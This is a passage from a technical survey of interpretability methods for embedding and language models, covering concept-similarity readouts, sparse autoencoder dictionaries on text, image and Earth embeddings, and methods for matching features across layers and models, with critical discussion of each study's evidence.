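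The Yelp results show that concept strengths can carry information that the concepts' names don't describe. Everything the last layer received had passed through the strengths of 100 concepts on topics such as food, museums, entertainment and politics. None of them stands for praise or complaint, but the model could tell good reviews from bad ones about as well as before. The strengths carried the sentiment jointly, so a reader could not find it by looking at the strongest concepts.

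Simhi and Markovitch's other test does depend on the names. Three graduate students saw only the top three concepts for about 20 examples from each dataset and had to choose each example's class. Simhi and Markovitch could then compare the students' choices with those of a classifier that used the original embeddings. If the names were shuffled, a student would see "Religion" and "Chemistry" for a football report and choose the wrong class. Agreement between the students and the classifier is therefore evidence that the top concepts mean what they appear to mean. Simhi and Markovitch also used language models as raters. These can rate many more examples, but they may have learned the same word associations as the model under study, so the students are the more independent check.

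Twenty examples per dataset is a small sample. If the students agreed with the classifier on 80% of them, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 18 percentage points. The students also saw only the top three concepts, so their success supports reading the top of the list, but not claiming that a text's 40th concept has risen above its 60th, or that one cosine is 0.04 higher than another.

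### "FC Barcelona" in three models

Simhi and Markovitch used CES to compare SBERT, SRoBERTa and ST5, three sentence-embedding models built on the transformers BERT, RoBERTa and T5. One of their test phrases was "FC Barcelona", a football club with long-standing ties to Catalan nationalism, so a model could reasonably place it near sport or politics.

The phrase was closer to politics than to sport in SBERT (by 0.15), but closer to sport in SRoBERTa (by 0.10) and ST5 (by 0.04). Unlike a CKA score, this result shows which concepts the models differ on and in which direction. That difference would matter to someone choosing a search model for a sports site.

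They made a similar comparison for "Manhattan Project", the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, whose name also contains the name of a part of New York. Some margins in the two comparisons are as small as 0.02.

The margins are differences within a model because raw cosines aren't comparable between models. In the toy example, the text has cosines of 0.8 with "sport" and 0.6 with "city". A second model could have the same vectors plus a third coordinate that equals 2 for every text and concept, and so carries no information. The cosines would rise to 0.96 and 0.92, which could be misread as evidence that the second model associates the text more strongly with both concepts.

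Taking differences only partly helps. In this example, the margin in favour of "sport" shrinks from 0.2 to 0.04, although the two models distinguish the concepts equally well. ST5's margin of 0.04 therefore need not reflect a weaker association with sport than SRoBERTa's 0.10. Even which concept scores higher can be misleading. If the third coordinate of the "sport" vector is 0.5 instead of 2, its cosine with the text drops to 0.72, and the readout favours "city" by 0.20. The text's vector is unchanged, but "city" is closer than "sport" to the part that all vectors share, so it scores higher with nearly everything.

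SBERT's lean towards politics could have such a cause. Measuring the same margin for several hundred other texts, including other football clubs and some unrelated phrases, would test this. If "apple pie" is also 0.15 closer to politics than to sport, the Barcelona result is uninteresting. If the margin is rarely more than 0.01 from zero, even 0.02 would be worth explaining.

A difference that survived this check could still come from how the models represent "FC Barcelona" or from how they represent "politics", because each model supplies its own vector for both. Comparisons from 2026 depend less on single words because they use labelled examples of each concept. The CES results for two phrases suggest a clear hypothesis about how SBERT differs from the other models, but they don't yet establish how the models differ in general.

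### "Government" from layer to layer

To trace concepts through the layers, Simhi and Markovitch treated each layer as its own embedding space. They ran the word "Government" through BERT and GPT-2, which processes text from left to right. At each layer, they averaged the token vectors into one vector and ranked the concepts by their closeness to it. Their plots show how the ranks of selected concepts change with depth. The blog summary has a similar picture for "Manhattan Project" in BERT.

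A CES trace, unlike Yun and colleagues' importance curves, follows a single text and uses concepts that are named from the start, so nobody has to guess labels from examples. This makes it attractive for questions such as "at which layer does the model stop treating this as a place name and start treating it as a weapons programme?"

However, the "Government" trace is weak evidence about BERT or GPT-2. The concepts that rise include "Transport" and "Medicine". Governments have ministries for both, which could explain the rise, but one could find a similar explanation for nearly any concept. Tracing an unrelated word such as "banana" would help, because if "Transport" also rises there, its rise has nothing to do with government.

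Plotting only ranks can make such movements look larger than they are. If 706 concepts were spread evenly over a cosine similarity range of 0.2, neighbouring concepts would be about 0.0003 apart, and a change of 0.01 would move a concept about 35 places. A concept can also rise in rank even if its own similarity stays the same, because the concepts above it fall.

The averaging also causes a problem for such a short text, because BERT normally receives a marker at each end of its input. If the average includes the markers' vectors, they make up two of the three vectors for a one-word text, and the trace would largely follow the markers.

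Simhi and Markovitch don't say in the paper or its appendices whether they embedded the concept names afresh at every layer. This is the most important detail, because it changes what the trace means. The definition of CES suggests that they did re-embed the names, since a model cut off after its fifth layer is itself an embedding model and should embed the concepts as well as the input. But they could also have computed the concept vectors once, at the final layer, and compared every layer with those.

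When concept vectors are recomputed at each layer, every cosine validly compares two vectors from the same layer, but both vectors can move between layers. Suppose that at layer 5 "Government" is at (1, 0), "Law" at (0.8, 0.6) and "Transport" at (0, 1). At layer 10 only "Transport" has moved, to (0.96, 0.28). Its cosine with "Government" has risen from 0 to 0.96, above that of "Law". The plot for "Government" changes dramatically even though the vector for "Government" hasn't moved. With this method, the trace shows how the relation between two words changes, but we can't tell from it which word moved.

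When the concept vectors come from the final layer, they stay fixed while the input's vector changes from layer to layer. This resembles the logit lens, which reads intermediate activations with the model's final output vocabulary. Yao and colleagues object to reusing directions across layers because an early layer may represent the same content in other directions. Suppose the three final vectors are "Government" at (1, 0), "Law" at (0.8, 0.6) and "Transport" at (0, 1), and an early layer has the same arrangement turned by 90 degrees. "Government" is then at (0, 1) in the early layer. Its top concept there appears to be "Transport", with a cosine of 1, and "Law" seems to replace it later. But within each layer, "Government" is closer to "Law" than to "Transport". A concept could therefore rise only because the layer's directions are approaching the final ones.

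A simple check could distinguish the two procedures, because the input "Government" is also a Wikipedia category. If the concept's text is just its name, the input and the concept are the same text, so their cosine must be exactly 1 at every layer when concept vectors are recomputed at each layer. With concept vectors from the final layer, the cosine would generally reach 1 only at that layer.

Bidusa and Markovitch say that they compute the concept vectors with the model's layers up to the point where they insert the concepts. When they insert concepts at a second, deeper point, they compute a new matrix, because the old one would no longer give cosines between the input and the concepts. This is the better procedure for anyone who repeats the trace, provided the plot also shows how far the concept vectors themselves have moved. Their description doesn't establish whether the 2023 code did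 the same.

### Changing a concept's strength

CES only reads vectors, so it can't show whether a model uses the concepts on the list. Bidusa and Markovitch inserted the concepts into the model, which made it possible to intervene on them. They imagined a person who wants restaurant recommendations and doesn't care about prices. In the model for Yelp reviews, they multiplied the strength of "Economy" by a discount factor before rebuilding the vector. The model then classified some previously negative reviews as positive, including one that complained about "7.25 for a margarita".

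The rebuilding step uses the pseudo-inverse of M, a matrix that turns a list of strengths back into a vector. As long as no concept vector is a combination of the others, lowering "Economy" leaves the other 99 strengths unchanged. The change therefore affects only the part of "Economy" that the other concepts don't share. Whatever "Economy" has in common with "Trade" and "Industry", which are also on the list, stays in place.

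Bidusa and Markovitch present the experiment, which is small, as a proof of concept. They show selected reviews but don't report how many changed. They had also retrained the last layer of the model they altered to work from the concepts, so the result doesn't transfer directly to the original model. They don't compare "Economy" with any other concept. Weakening "Potato museums" by the same factor and counting the reviews that flip would show how much of the effect is about prices.

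## 2024 to 2026: learning concepts from embedding models themselves

None of the 100 Wikipedia concepts in Bidusa and Markovitch's Yelp experiment stood for praise or complaint, but a dictionary learned from the model's own embeddings could include a feature that does. From 2024 on, researchers learned such dictionaries by training sparse autoencoders on the outputs of embedding models, first to explain a single model and then to compare several.

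Most earlier sparse autoencoders worked on language-model activations, with one vector per token. An embedding model produces one vector per document, so the same text provides much less training data. If 425,000 abstracts have 200 tokens each, a language model produces 85 million vectors at every layer, but an embedding model produces only 425,000. Each embedding also has to represent everything its document is about. An abstract may combine a kind of star, a telescope, a statistical method and a sceptical tone, and K has to be large enough for all of them. Labelling is harder too, because a labeller can see which documents activate a feature but not which words are responsible.

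Embeddings are in one respect easier to study than a language model's activations. The model's later layers can process an activation in almost any way, but a search engine only compares an embedding's direction with those of other embeddings. Researchers can therefore calculate exactly how much each feature contributes to a search result.

### Features of scientific abstracts

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Ye and colleagues embedded 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 machine learning abstracts with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. They trained separate TopK dictionaries for the two fields, with two to nine times as many features as the embeddings have coordinates and 16 to 128 active features per abstract. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the embeddings better, but doubling the number of features reduced the error by only about 8–12%.

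O'Neill and colleagues labelled the features in the usual way, by having GPT-4o write each label from the five abstracts that activated the feature most strongly and some that didn't activate it. To test the labels, they had GPT-4o-mini use each one to rate how likely the feature was to be active on six other abstracts, three of which activated it, and correlated these ratings with whether the feature was actually active. The median correlation was between 0.85 and 0.98 for the astrophysics dictionaries, but between 0.65 and 0.71 for the machine learning ones. Smaller dictionaries with fewer active features scored higher, probably because their features are coarser and easier to describe.

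Six abstracts are very few for judging one label, although the median over thousands of features is more reliable. As with Gao and colleagues' "stop" feature, the test can also fail to detect that a label is too broad, such as "galaxies" for a feature that responds only to dwarf galaxies.

The features covered scientific topics from narrow to broad, and less expected things such as humorous writing and criticism of scientific theories. O'Neill and colleagues describe two ways the features relate to one another. One is feature splitting, in which a feature in a smaller dictionary corresponds to several narrower features in a larger one. To find these cases, they matched each feature in the larger dictionary to the feature in the smaller one whose direction had the highest cosine similarity to its own. Even a feature for an entirely new concept has a nearest neighbour, so a match counts as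 splitting only if the similarity is high.

A feature family is a group of features within a single dictionary, made up of a broad "parent" feature that is active on many texts and several "child" features for narrower topics, each active on fewer. Splitting and families both complicate comparisons between models. Suppose model A's dictionary has a feature for galaxies, while model B's has one for spiral galaxies and one for dwarf galaxies. Pairing features one to one could leave A's galaxy feature without a partner, even though B also encodes galaxies.

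O'Neill and colleagues also used the features to adjust searches. They encoded a query's embedding, changed the strength of a feature, decoded the result and searched with the new vector. In the earlier toy example, a query at (0.8, 0.6) has "sport" at 0.8 and "city" at 0.6. Setting "city" to zero gives (0.8, 0), so the search favours texts about sport regardless of place. Decoding also discards whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct, so the search results can change even if nobody edits a feature.

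### Whether the features account for search results

In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) measured the effect of this loss. They trained dictionaries on SimLM, a model that embeds queries and passages for search, using about 8.8 million passages and half a million queries from MS MARCO, a standard search dataset. The dictionaries had 32 times as many features as SimLM's embeddings have coordinates. They used BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest features across a batch of texts instead of exactly K for each text, so a complicated passage can have more active features than a simple one.

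They then replaced all the embeddings with their reconstructions and ran the searches again. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average over queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if no relevant passage is in the top ten. The last row of the table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini could pick out a random passage mixed in with nine that strongly activate the same feature. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

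| | Original SimLM | K = 32 | K = 64 | K = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance not explained | – | 19.0% | 14.6% | 10.7% |
| MRR, top ten | 0.411 | 0.328 | 0.347 | 0.371 |
| Relevant passages found in top 1,000 | 98.6% | 96.4% | 97.3% | 98.0% |
| Odd passage identified | – | 85.9% | 80.8% | 76.4% |

Searches using the reconstructions still find nearly all the relevant passages but are worse at ranking them first. With K = 32, the MRR falls by a fifth. Raising K recovers about half of this loss but makes the features less coherent.

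Park and colleagues also tested whether people could use the features to predict SimLM's rankings. Annotators saw a query, two passages, and the descriptions and strengths of the active features, and had to say which passage SimLM ranked higher. They were right in 90–94% of cases. Some of these are easy to guess without the features, since a good search model usually prefers the passage that better answers the query. The most informative pairs are those in which SimLM put an irrelevant passage in its top 1,000 and left a relevant one out. Judging by relevance alone would give the wrong answer here, but the annotators were right 92.1% of the time. (The relevance labels are imperfect, because every passage except the official answer counted as irrelevant, even if it also answered the query.)

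Park and colleagues also searched using only the features. They treated each feature like a word in a traditional search index, so a passage scores only if it shares active features with the query, and rare features get more weight. The best version reached an MRR of 0.368, which is 90% of SimLM's score. BM25, the classic word-matching method, scored 0.183. So the overlap in features accounts for most of SimLM's advantage over word matching on this dataset.

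### Four vision-language models

A vision-language embedding model puts images and texts in the same space, so that a photo of a surfer lies near its caption. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained a separate dictionary for each of four such models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. For each model, they used 600,000 embeddings of COCO photos and captions, scaled to length 1. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the embeddings better than an older factorisation method at the same sparsity. The BatchTopK variant did slightly better than the other autoencoders, so the researchers used it for the rest of the study.

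Before interpreting the features, Papadimitriou and colleagues checked whether training again would produce the same ones. They trained five dictionaries of 4,096 features on SigLIP2, each from a different random starting point. For every pair of dictionaries, they matched the features one to one to maximize the average cosine between partners. The average was only 0.16 across all features, but it was 0.92 when they matched only the 512 features with the most energy, their term for a feature's average strength over the dataset. Those 512 features account for about 99% of the total energy.

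If those 512 features match equally well in the full comparison, the other 3,584 have an average cosine of only about 0.05, so they are practically unrelated to the features they are matched with. Some of these low-energy features are still meaningful, such as "yaks" and "valentines day hearts", while the high-energy features include "red" and "two women". This matters when comparing models because an interesting difference would be easiest to overlook among the rare concepts. A yak feature that appears in CLIP's dictionary but not in SigLIP's could be an accident of training.

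They also varied the mix of training data from five images per text to five texts per image. More images produced more image features, but the high-energy features stayed in similar places on two-dimensional maps of the dictionaries. This comparison is visual, so it is weaker evidence than the matching across random starting points, though that matching covers only SigLIP2.

To see whether a feature responds to images, texts or both, Papadimitriou and colleagues calculated a modality score:

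modality score = average strength on images / (average strength on images + average strength on texts)

A score of 1 means the feature is active only on images, 0 means only on texts, and 0.5 means equally on both. In all four models, the scores cluster at 0 and 1, and this pattern is much stronger when each feature is weighted by its energy. Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that almost all features are specific to one modality, although they show this in histograms and don't give a percentage.

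This is surprising for models meant to bring images and texts together. Part of the explanation is that they do so incompletely. In every model, two images are typically closer to each other than an image is to a text, so image and text embeddings occupy separate regions. However, the features' directions are less tied to one modality than their activity is. Papadimitriou and colleagues used each direction as a classifier to separate images from texts. Many high-energy directions were almost perfect, but a substantial number of directions did little better than guessing, especially in CLIP and AIMv2. Those directions must encode something other than modality.

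They attribute the mismatch to the sparse autoencoder's cutoff. Suppose a surfing feature scores 0.34 on captions about surfing and 0.30 on photos of it. If the cutoff is 0.32, the feature is active only on captions, even though the scores are close. But a consistent gap would normally help the feature's direction separate captions from photos, so the cutoff may not fully explain the mismatch. The encoder has its own weights, so it could respond to modality even when the decoder's direction hardly does.

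A reader of these dictionaries would therefore often find one feature for surfing in photos and another for surfing in captions. The Bridge Score identifies such pairs. For features i and j with directions dᵢ and dⱼ, it is

Bᵢⱼ = (average of zᵢ on the image × zⱼ on its caption) × (dᵢ · dⱼ)

where the average runs over matching images and captions. The first factor is large if the two features are often strong together, and the second if their directions are similar. In CLIP, for example, a text feature for bananas has high scores with image features for bananas on a table, in someone's hand or cut into pieces.

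The Bridge Scores in the whole table add up to the average dot product between the reconstructed embeddings of matching images and captions. This is because the dot product of two reconstructed embeddings is a sum over all pairs of features, and each pair contributes its two strengths multiplied by the dot product of its two directions. For example, if an image feature has strength 0.5, a text feature has strength 0.4 and the dot product of their directions is 0.6, the pair adds 0.12 to the similarity of that image and caption.

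But the score is also higher for common features. If the same two features are active together on only 1% of pairs, their Bridge Score is 0.0012. A feature active on most photos and one active on most captions will often be active together even if their meanings are unrelated. Recomputing the table with shuffled captions and subtracting the result would remove this effect.

The study mostly finds similarities between the models. All four separate images from texts, though CLIP and AIMv2 seem to have more directions that are nearly independent of modality. Papadimitriou and colleagues compared how the scores were distributed in each model and did not match features between models, so their results don't show whether CLIP encodes a particular concept that SigLIP lacks. The cosine they used to compare training runs couldn't match features between models, because two models have different axes.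 Dictionaries shared between models, which other researchers developed in 2025 and 2026, are one way to avoid this problem.

### Embeddings of places

Earth embeddings represent locations instead of documents. Some come from location encoders, which turn a latitude and longitude into a vector. In *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) studied several of these encoders, including SatCLIP, trained with satellite images; GeoCLIP, trained with ordinary photographs; and Climplicit, built around climate. They trained sparse autoencoders on two sets of 100,000 locations, one spread evenly over land and the other concentrated in places that people visit and photograph.

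With about 20 active features per location, the dictionaries explained over 90% of the variance for SatCLIP and Climplicit, but only 52% for GeoCLIP on the evenly spread locations and 65% on the visited ones. The places that activated a given GeoCLIP feature also looked less alike and lay further apart. GeoCLIP may encode more detail about each place than 20 features can express. The dictionaries were also unusually small, with as many features as the embedding has dimensions, and larger ones might narrow the gap between GeoCLIP and the other two models.

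The labels in this study need particular care because Betti and colleagues interpreted a feature by looking at pictures taken where it is strongest, but a location encoder receives only coordinates. One Climplicit feature is strongest at archaeological sites in the Middle East, and another at places in the same region with pictures of a wedding canopy and a dance. Both features seem more likely to encode parts of the Middle East than concepts of archaeology and weddings.

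They also tried a fixed list of 2,000 nouns from image captions. Their method, SpLiCE, approximates an embedding as a weighted sum of the text embeddings of a few nouns, whereas CES computes the embedding's cosine similarity with every concept. For Paris, GeoCLIP's readout was detailed and specific to the city, while SatCLIP's was about land cover in general. For Siberia, GeoCLIP's top concepts included "tundra" along with words unrelated to geography. Climplicit's readout made some sense for the Sahara but less for Paris and Siberia.

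This matches what one would expect from the training data, but the encoders weren't tested under the same conditions. GeoCLIP already shares a space with a text encoder. For the others, Betti and colleagues had to fine-tune a text encoder to fit, so an odd readout may come from a poor fit rather than from the location encoder. The readouts also leave out most of each embedding. On the evenly spread locations, GeoCLIP's reconstructions had an average cosine of about 0.44 with the originals, which corresponds to capturing roughly 19% of a vector's squared length.

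Other Earth embeddings describe individual pixels of satellite imagery. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) compares two of these, AlphaEarth and Tessera. Both represent a year of observations of a 10-metre square, but only AlphaEarth takes the surrounding pixels into account. With 16 active features per pixel, the trained dictionaries left 2.7% of the variance unexplained for AlphaEarth and 8.4% for Tessera. However, AlphaEarth has 64 coordinates and Tessera 128, which makes it easier to explain AlphaEarth's variance with 16 features. The first 16 principal components, the directions along which the embeddings vary most, also explain more of the variance in AlphaEarth (70%) than in Tessera (52%).

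The most valuable part of their study is a baseline in which they fixed the decoder's directions at random and trained only the encoder, so the dictionary itself was not learned. They then tested how well individual features identified 20 groups of concepts, such as water and cropland, taken from published maps.

| AlphaEarth, 16 active features | Trained dictionary | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
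| Variance not explained | 2.7% | 22% |
| Features that identify at most one concept group | 88% | 89% |

Sparsity alone makes features look specific. Random directions match the trained dictionary's 88%, whereas a raw coordinate of AlphaEarth identifies a median of 12 groups. Most of the 88% are features that identify no group at all. A feature that is inactive elsewhere counts as identifying a group only if it is active on at least 30% of the group's pixels, and the average feature is active on only 1.6% of all pixels.

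This casts doubt on other comparisons of how interpretable two models' features are. Benson and colleagues also applied Betti and colleagues' consistency scores to AlphaEarth, and the trained dictionary did only slightly better than the random one. So GeoCLIP's lower scores could partly reflect how its embeddings vary across the map, regardless of the dictionary. Using a random dictionary as a baseline for each encoder would help settle this.

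Even a feature with a plausible meaning may mainly mark a region. Benson and colleagues picked out three AlphaEarth features for woody vegetation, one strongest in tropical rainforest climates, one in dry climates and one in the far north. When they divided forests into compact areas at random, those areas matched the climate and vegetation maps about as well as the features did, so the features may not represent three distinct types of vegetation. They also cite work from the same period in which Young and Keshav trained one dictionary per region and followed its features over time to track events such as fires.

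### Gemini and Nemotron, feature by feature

A 2025 toolkit uses a language model's sparse autoencoder features as an embedding of each text. Users can then compare datasets, for instance to find topics that are more common in one collection than in another. The toolkit doesn't compare embedding models, because the model stays the same throughout.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, matched features between two current text embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. For each model, they trained dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on about 90 million texts.

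The comparison is part of a larger theory, which assumes that a model's embeddings are sparse sums of a fixed stock of basic features, called atoms. Under this assumption, a good dictionary of limited size provably recovers the most common atoms first. A dictionary of size m recovers an atom if the share of texts containing it exceeds a constant times the combined share of all the atoms beyond the m most common. This guarantee is weak. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the number guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of m, so a dictionary 16 times larger is guaranteed to recover only four times as many atoms. In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more atoms than the theory guarantees.

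According to the theory, a broad feature lost to feature splitting as the dictionary grows should return once the dictionary is large enough to hold both it and the narrower features that replaced it. Peng and colleagues found examples in Gemini. With 512 features, one feature was active on 88–100% of words starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" or "as". With 2,048 features, "ab", "ap" and "as" had separate features, and the remaining general feature was active on only 24–39% of those words. With 131,072 features, a general feature was active on at least 93% of each group, and every group also had its own feature. The drop at intermediate sizes disappeared when they gave the smaller dictionaries as many active features (K) as the largest ones, so too low a K may cause much of the splitting. Comparisons between two models should therefore use the same dictionary size and the same K, preferably with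 large values for both.

To match features across the models, they correlated the features' strengths over 89 million shared texts. Because this method doesn't compare directions, it works even though Gemini's embeddings have 3,072 coordinates and Nemotron's have 4,096. In the largest dictionaries, about 11,000 pairs had a correlation of at least 0.7, covering 8% of each dictionary. About 27,000 pairs, covering 21%, had a correlation of at least 0.5. Larger dictionaries had more matching pairs, but the share of features with a match generally fell. The matches include features for mechanical bearings, comments in source code, and the plant genus milkvetch.

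Their examples show how loose a match can be. One pair, with a correlation of 0.60, looks like a shared concept of telescopes.

| Text | Gemini feature | Nemotron feature |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the key properties of a telescope | 0.222 | 0.127 |
| Advice against zoom binoculars for astronomy | 0.023 | 0.203 |
| Question about building a spectrometer | 0.000 | 0.173 |
| Description of a compound microscope | 0.000 | 0.149 |
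| The place name "Lens Creek" | 0.000 | 0.052 |

The Gemini feature is mostly about telescopes, while the Nemotron feature covers lenses and optical instruments in general. The models share this feature at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. Sometimes the Gemini feature is the broader one. In a pair for half-angle formulas in trigonometry, the Gemini feature is also active on some double-angle problems where the Nemotron feature is zero.

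Peng and colleagues suggest that different models might be built from the same atoms, each with its own directions for them. The matches fit this idea, but the test was very unlikely to refute it. The theory guarantees only that dictionaries recover the most common atoms, so it would still hold if a large share of features went unmatched. The two models may also agree partly because they learned from similar text. The texts for the dictionaries came from datasets that Nvidia had used to fine-tune Nemotron, which could favour concepts that Nemotron represents well.

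The unmatched features also don't show that the models encode different things. Within a single model, dictionaries of 16,384 features trained on different collections of text shared only 22–61% of their features by correlation. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 8% between models, because smaller dictionaries generally have higher matching rates. The right baseline would be two dictionaries of 131,072 features for Gemini alone, trained on the same texts from different random starting points. If only 10% of their features matched at 0.7, the 8% between Gemini and Nemotron would not be evidence that the two models differ.

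## 2024 to 2025: matching separately learned features from layer to layer

Yun and colleagues could follow a factor through BERT because all its layers shared one dictionary. Most sparse autoencoders released in 2024 covered only one layer each. For example, Gemma Scope, Google's collection for its open Gemma 2 models, has a separate dictionary for every layer. Feature numbers don't carry over from one dictionary to the next, so following a concept first requires working out which features in different layers represent it.

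Researchers tried to match features across layers using the dictionaries' weights and the features' strengths on large amounts of text. They could use the weights because neighbouring layers, unlike separate models, have roughly the same axes.

### SAE Match

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, introduced SAE Match, which uses only the weights. The Gemma Scope dictionaries give each feature a threshold θ. A score below the threshold becomes zero, and a score above it stays as it is. The decoder directions all have about the same length, so the thresholds hold the information about how large a vector each feature adds. SAE Match moves this information into the weights, a step called folding. For each feature:

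- divide the encoder weights and bias by θ
- multiply the decoder direction by θ
- set the threshold to 1

Folding doesn't change the dictionary's output. A feature with a threshold of 10, a score of 12 and a direction of length 1 contributes a vector of length 12. After folding, the score is 1.2 and the direction has length 10, so the vector still has length 12.

SAE Match then pairs every feature at one layer with exactly one feature at the next. Among all possible pairings π, it looks for the one that minimises

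Σᵢ ‖dᵢ − d′_π(i)‖²

where dᵢ and d′ are the folded directions at the two layers. This is a linear assignment problem, for which standard algorithms exist. Balagansky and colleagues also included the encoder weights and biases in the error. Using the decoder alone worked about as well, and using the encoder alone worked poorly.

Suppose layer 5 has "sport" at (1, 0), "city" at (0, 1) and "weather" at (−0.28, 0.96). Layer 6 has three unlabelled features: feature 1 at (0.6, 0.8), feature 2 at (0.96, 0.28) and feature 3 at (0, 1). "City" and feature 3 have a threshold of 2, so folding doubles the length of their directions. The others have a threshold of 1, so their lengths stay the same. The table gives the squared distances before and after folding.

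| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.08 → 0.08 | 2.00 → 5.00 |
| City | 0.40 → 1.80 | 1.44 → 3.88 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Weather | 0.80 → 0.80 | 2.00 → 2.00 | 0.08 → 1.16 |

Before folding, the best of the six pairings matches "sport" with feature 2, "city" with feature 1 and "weather" with feature 3, for a total of 0.56. "City" and feature 3 have identical directions, but matching them would leave feature 1 for "weather" and raise the total to 0.88. After folding, the first pairing's total is 3.04 and the second's is still 0.88, so "city" is matched with feature 3, its exact continuation. "Weather" is matched with feature 1, which isn't very similar to it, because every feature must have a partner.

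Balagansky and colleagues motivate folding by the growth of the residual stream with depth, but growth that scales every direction in a layer equally wouldn't affect this pairing. Every pairing uses each direction once, so the squared lengths always add up to the same total and only the dot products matter. Doubling every direction at layer 6, for example, doubles every dot product and leaves the best pairing unchanged. Any benefit from folding decoder directions must therefore come from differences in threshold between features in the same layer.

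The evidence for folding is mixed. Folded matching gave a lower squared error, but Balagansky and colleagues measured this error on the folded weights, which is what folded matching minimises. Better evidence is that its pairs were more often active together and that a language model judged more of them to have the same meaning. In a follow-up, *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025), Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues found that folding had almost no effect on the quality of the pairing between layers 14 and 15 unless the match included the encoder biases. Folding did help convert feature strengths from one layer's scale to the next.

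### How far features persist in Gemma 2

Balagansky and colleagues tested SAE Match on Gemma 2 2B, using about 16,000 features per layer. Neuronpedia, a public website, has descriptions that GPT-4o wrote for these features. GPT-4o mini compared the descriptions of matched features and marked each pair as the same, possibly the same or different.

Hardly any matched pairs in the early layers had the same meaning, and the share began to rise only after layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to the dictionaries, whose average number of active features jumps from layer to layer at the start of the model (141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3, 125 at layer 4). When they chose dictionaries with more similar averages, the matched features reconstructed the next layer better. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the matches are still poor from layer 5 to layer 9, where the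 average stays between 68 and 73. Early features may also be harder to describe, which would make the descriptions a poor test of whether two features match. Matched features in these early layers were still sometimes active together.

Balagansky and colleagues followed features from layers 10, 12 and 20 to all later layers. Similarity fell gradually and remained substantial for about five layers. They matched distant layers both directly and by chaining matches between neighbouring layers. Chaining worked for nearby layers but drifted over longer distances. Errors accumulate along a chain, so if 90% of the matches at each step are right and errors are independent, only 59% of five-step chains are right throughout.

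They also used the matches to skip a layer. They encoded the vector at layer t, assigned each feature's strength to its match at layer t+1, and decoded with the dictionary of layer t+1. From layer 10 on, replacing the true vector with this approximation hurt the model's predictions only slightly. But reusing the reconstruction from layer t, without any matching, worked as well in the later layers and better in the early ones. The result therefore mostly reflects how little one layer changes the residual stream, rather than the quality of the matches.

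### Matching by activations

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared features by when they are active. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small, whose dictionaries have 24,576 features per layer, and calculated four measures for every pair of features in neighbouring layers. One is the ordinary correlation between the two strengths. The others only count whether each feature is active:

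- Jaccard similarity: tokens where both are active, divided by tokens where at least one is
- sufficiency: the share of the earlier feature's tokens on which the later one is also active
- necessity: the share of the later feature's tokens on which the earlier one is also active

If the earlier feature is active on 100 tokens and the later one only on 50 of those, necessity is 1 and sufficiency is 0.5. This pattern suggests that the later feature is a narrower version of the earlier one. In one such case that Balcells and colleagues found, a layer 2 feature for "evidence" of any kind leads to a layer 4 feature for evidence in court.

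They counted a feature as passed through if some feature at the next layer had a correlation of at least 0.95 with it. By this standard, more than half of the features appear or disappear at each layer, rising to 80% in the later layers. In Gemma 2, by contrast, matches got better with depth. The two studies used different dictionaries and definitions of a match as well as different models, so they don't show whether the models themselves differ. An experimenter also set the 0.95 threshold by judgement, adjusting it until paired descriptions seemed equivalent.

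These descriptions are unreliable, as the study's own examples show. One feature passes through the first six layers with correlations of at least 0.96, but its descriptions range from "instances of the word 'panic'" to "Words related to a sense of urgency or crisis". Another feature responds to the words "pad" and "pads", but its description is about padding and cushioning. A judge who sees only descriptions, as in the SAE Match test, could reject a pair of nearly identical features.

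Some later features seem to combine earlier ones. A layer 2 feature for Estonia is almost never active unless two layer 1 features are also active, one for the Baltic region and one mainly for place names, especially in Estonia. Balcells and colleagues compare this to a logical AND, but an AND would also require the Estonia feature to be active whenever both earlier features are, which this evidence doesn't show.

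A feature that disappears may still be in the model but missing from the next dictionary. To check this, Balcells and colleagues took the part of the next layer's vector that the dictionary failed to reconstruct and measured how much of it lay along the lost feature's direction. They found no sign of the lost features there and suggest that the features had split or merged instead. The check can't detect a concept that remains in the unreconstructed part but along a new direction.

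They had also tried comparing decoder directions but dropped the idea after unpromising early results. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two features can have the same direction and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together, even when both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly. For example, one dictionary might have a single feature for cities while another has one for European cities and one for all other cities. These last two can have the same direction but are never active on the same token.

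How much this matters depends on which vectors the dictionaries describe. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) compares matching by weights with a new method. For each feature, the new method takes the tokens where the feature is strongest and looks up the model's vectors for those tokens at one reference layer. Two features match if one set of vectors has to move only a little to become the other. The table shows how often a language model judged the matched features to be similar.

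| | SAE Match | Nearest direction by cosine | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, residual stream, layer 5 to 6 | 55.6% | 66.2% | 68.2% |
| GPT-2, residual stream, layer 5 to 11 | 22.2% | 20.0% | 23.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP outputs, layer 12 to 13 | 17.2% | 20.4% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP outputs, layer 12 to 25 | 6.6% | 10.0% | 33.6% |

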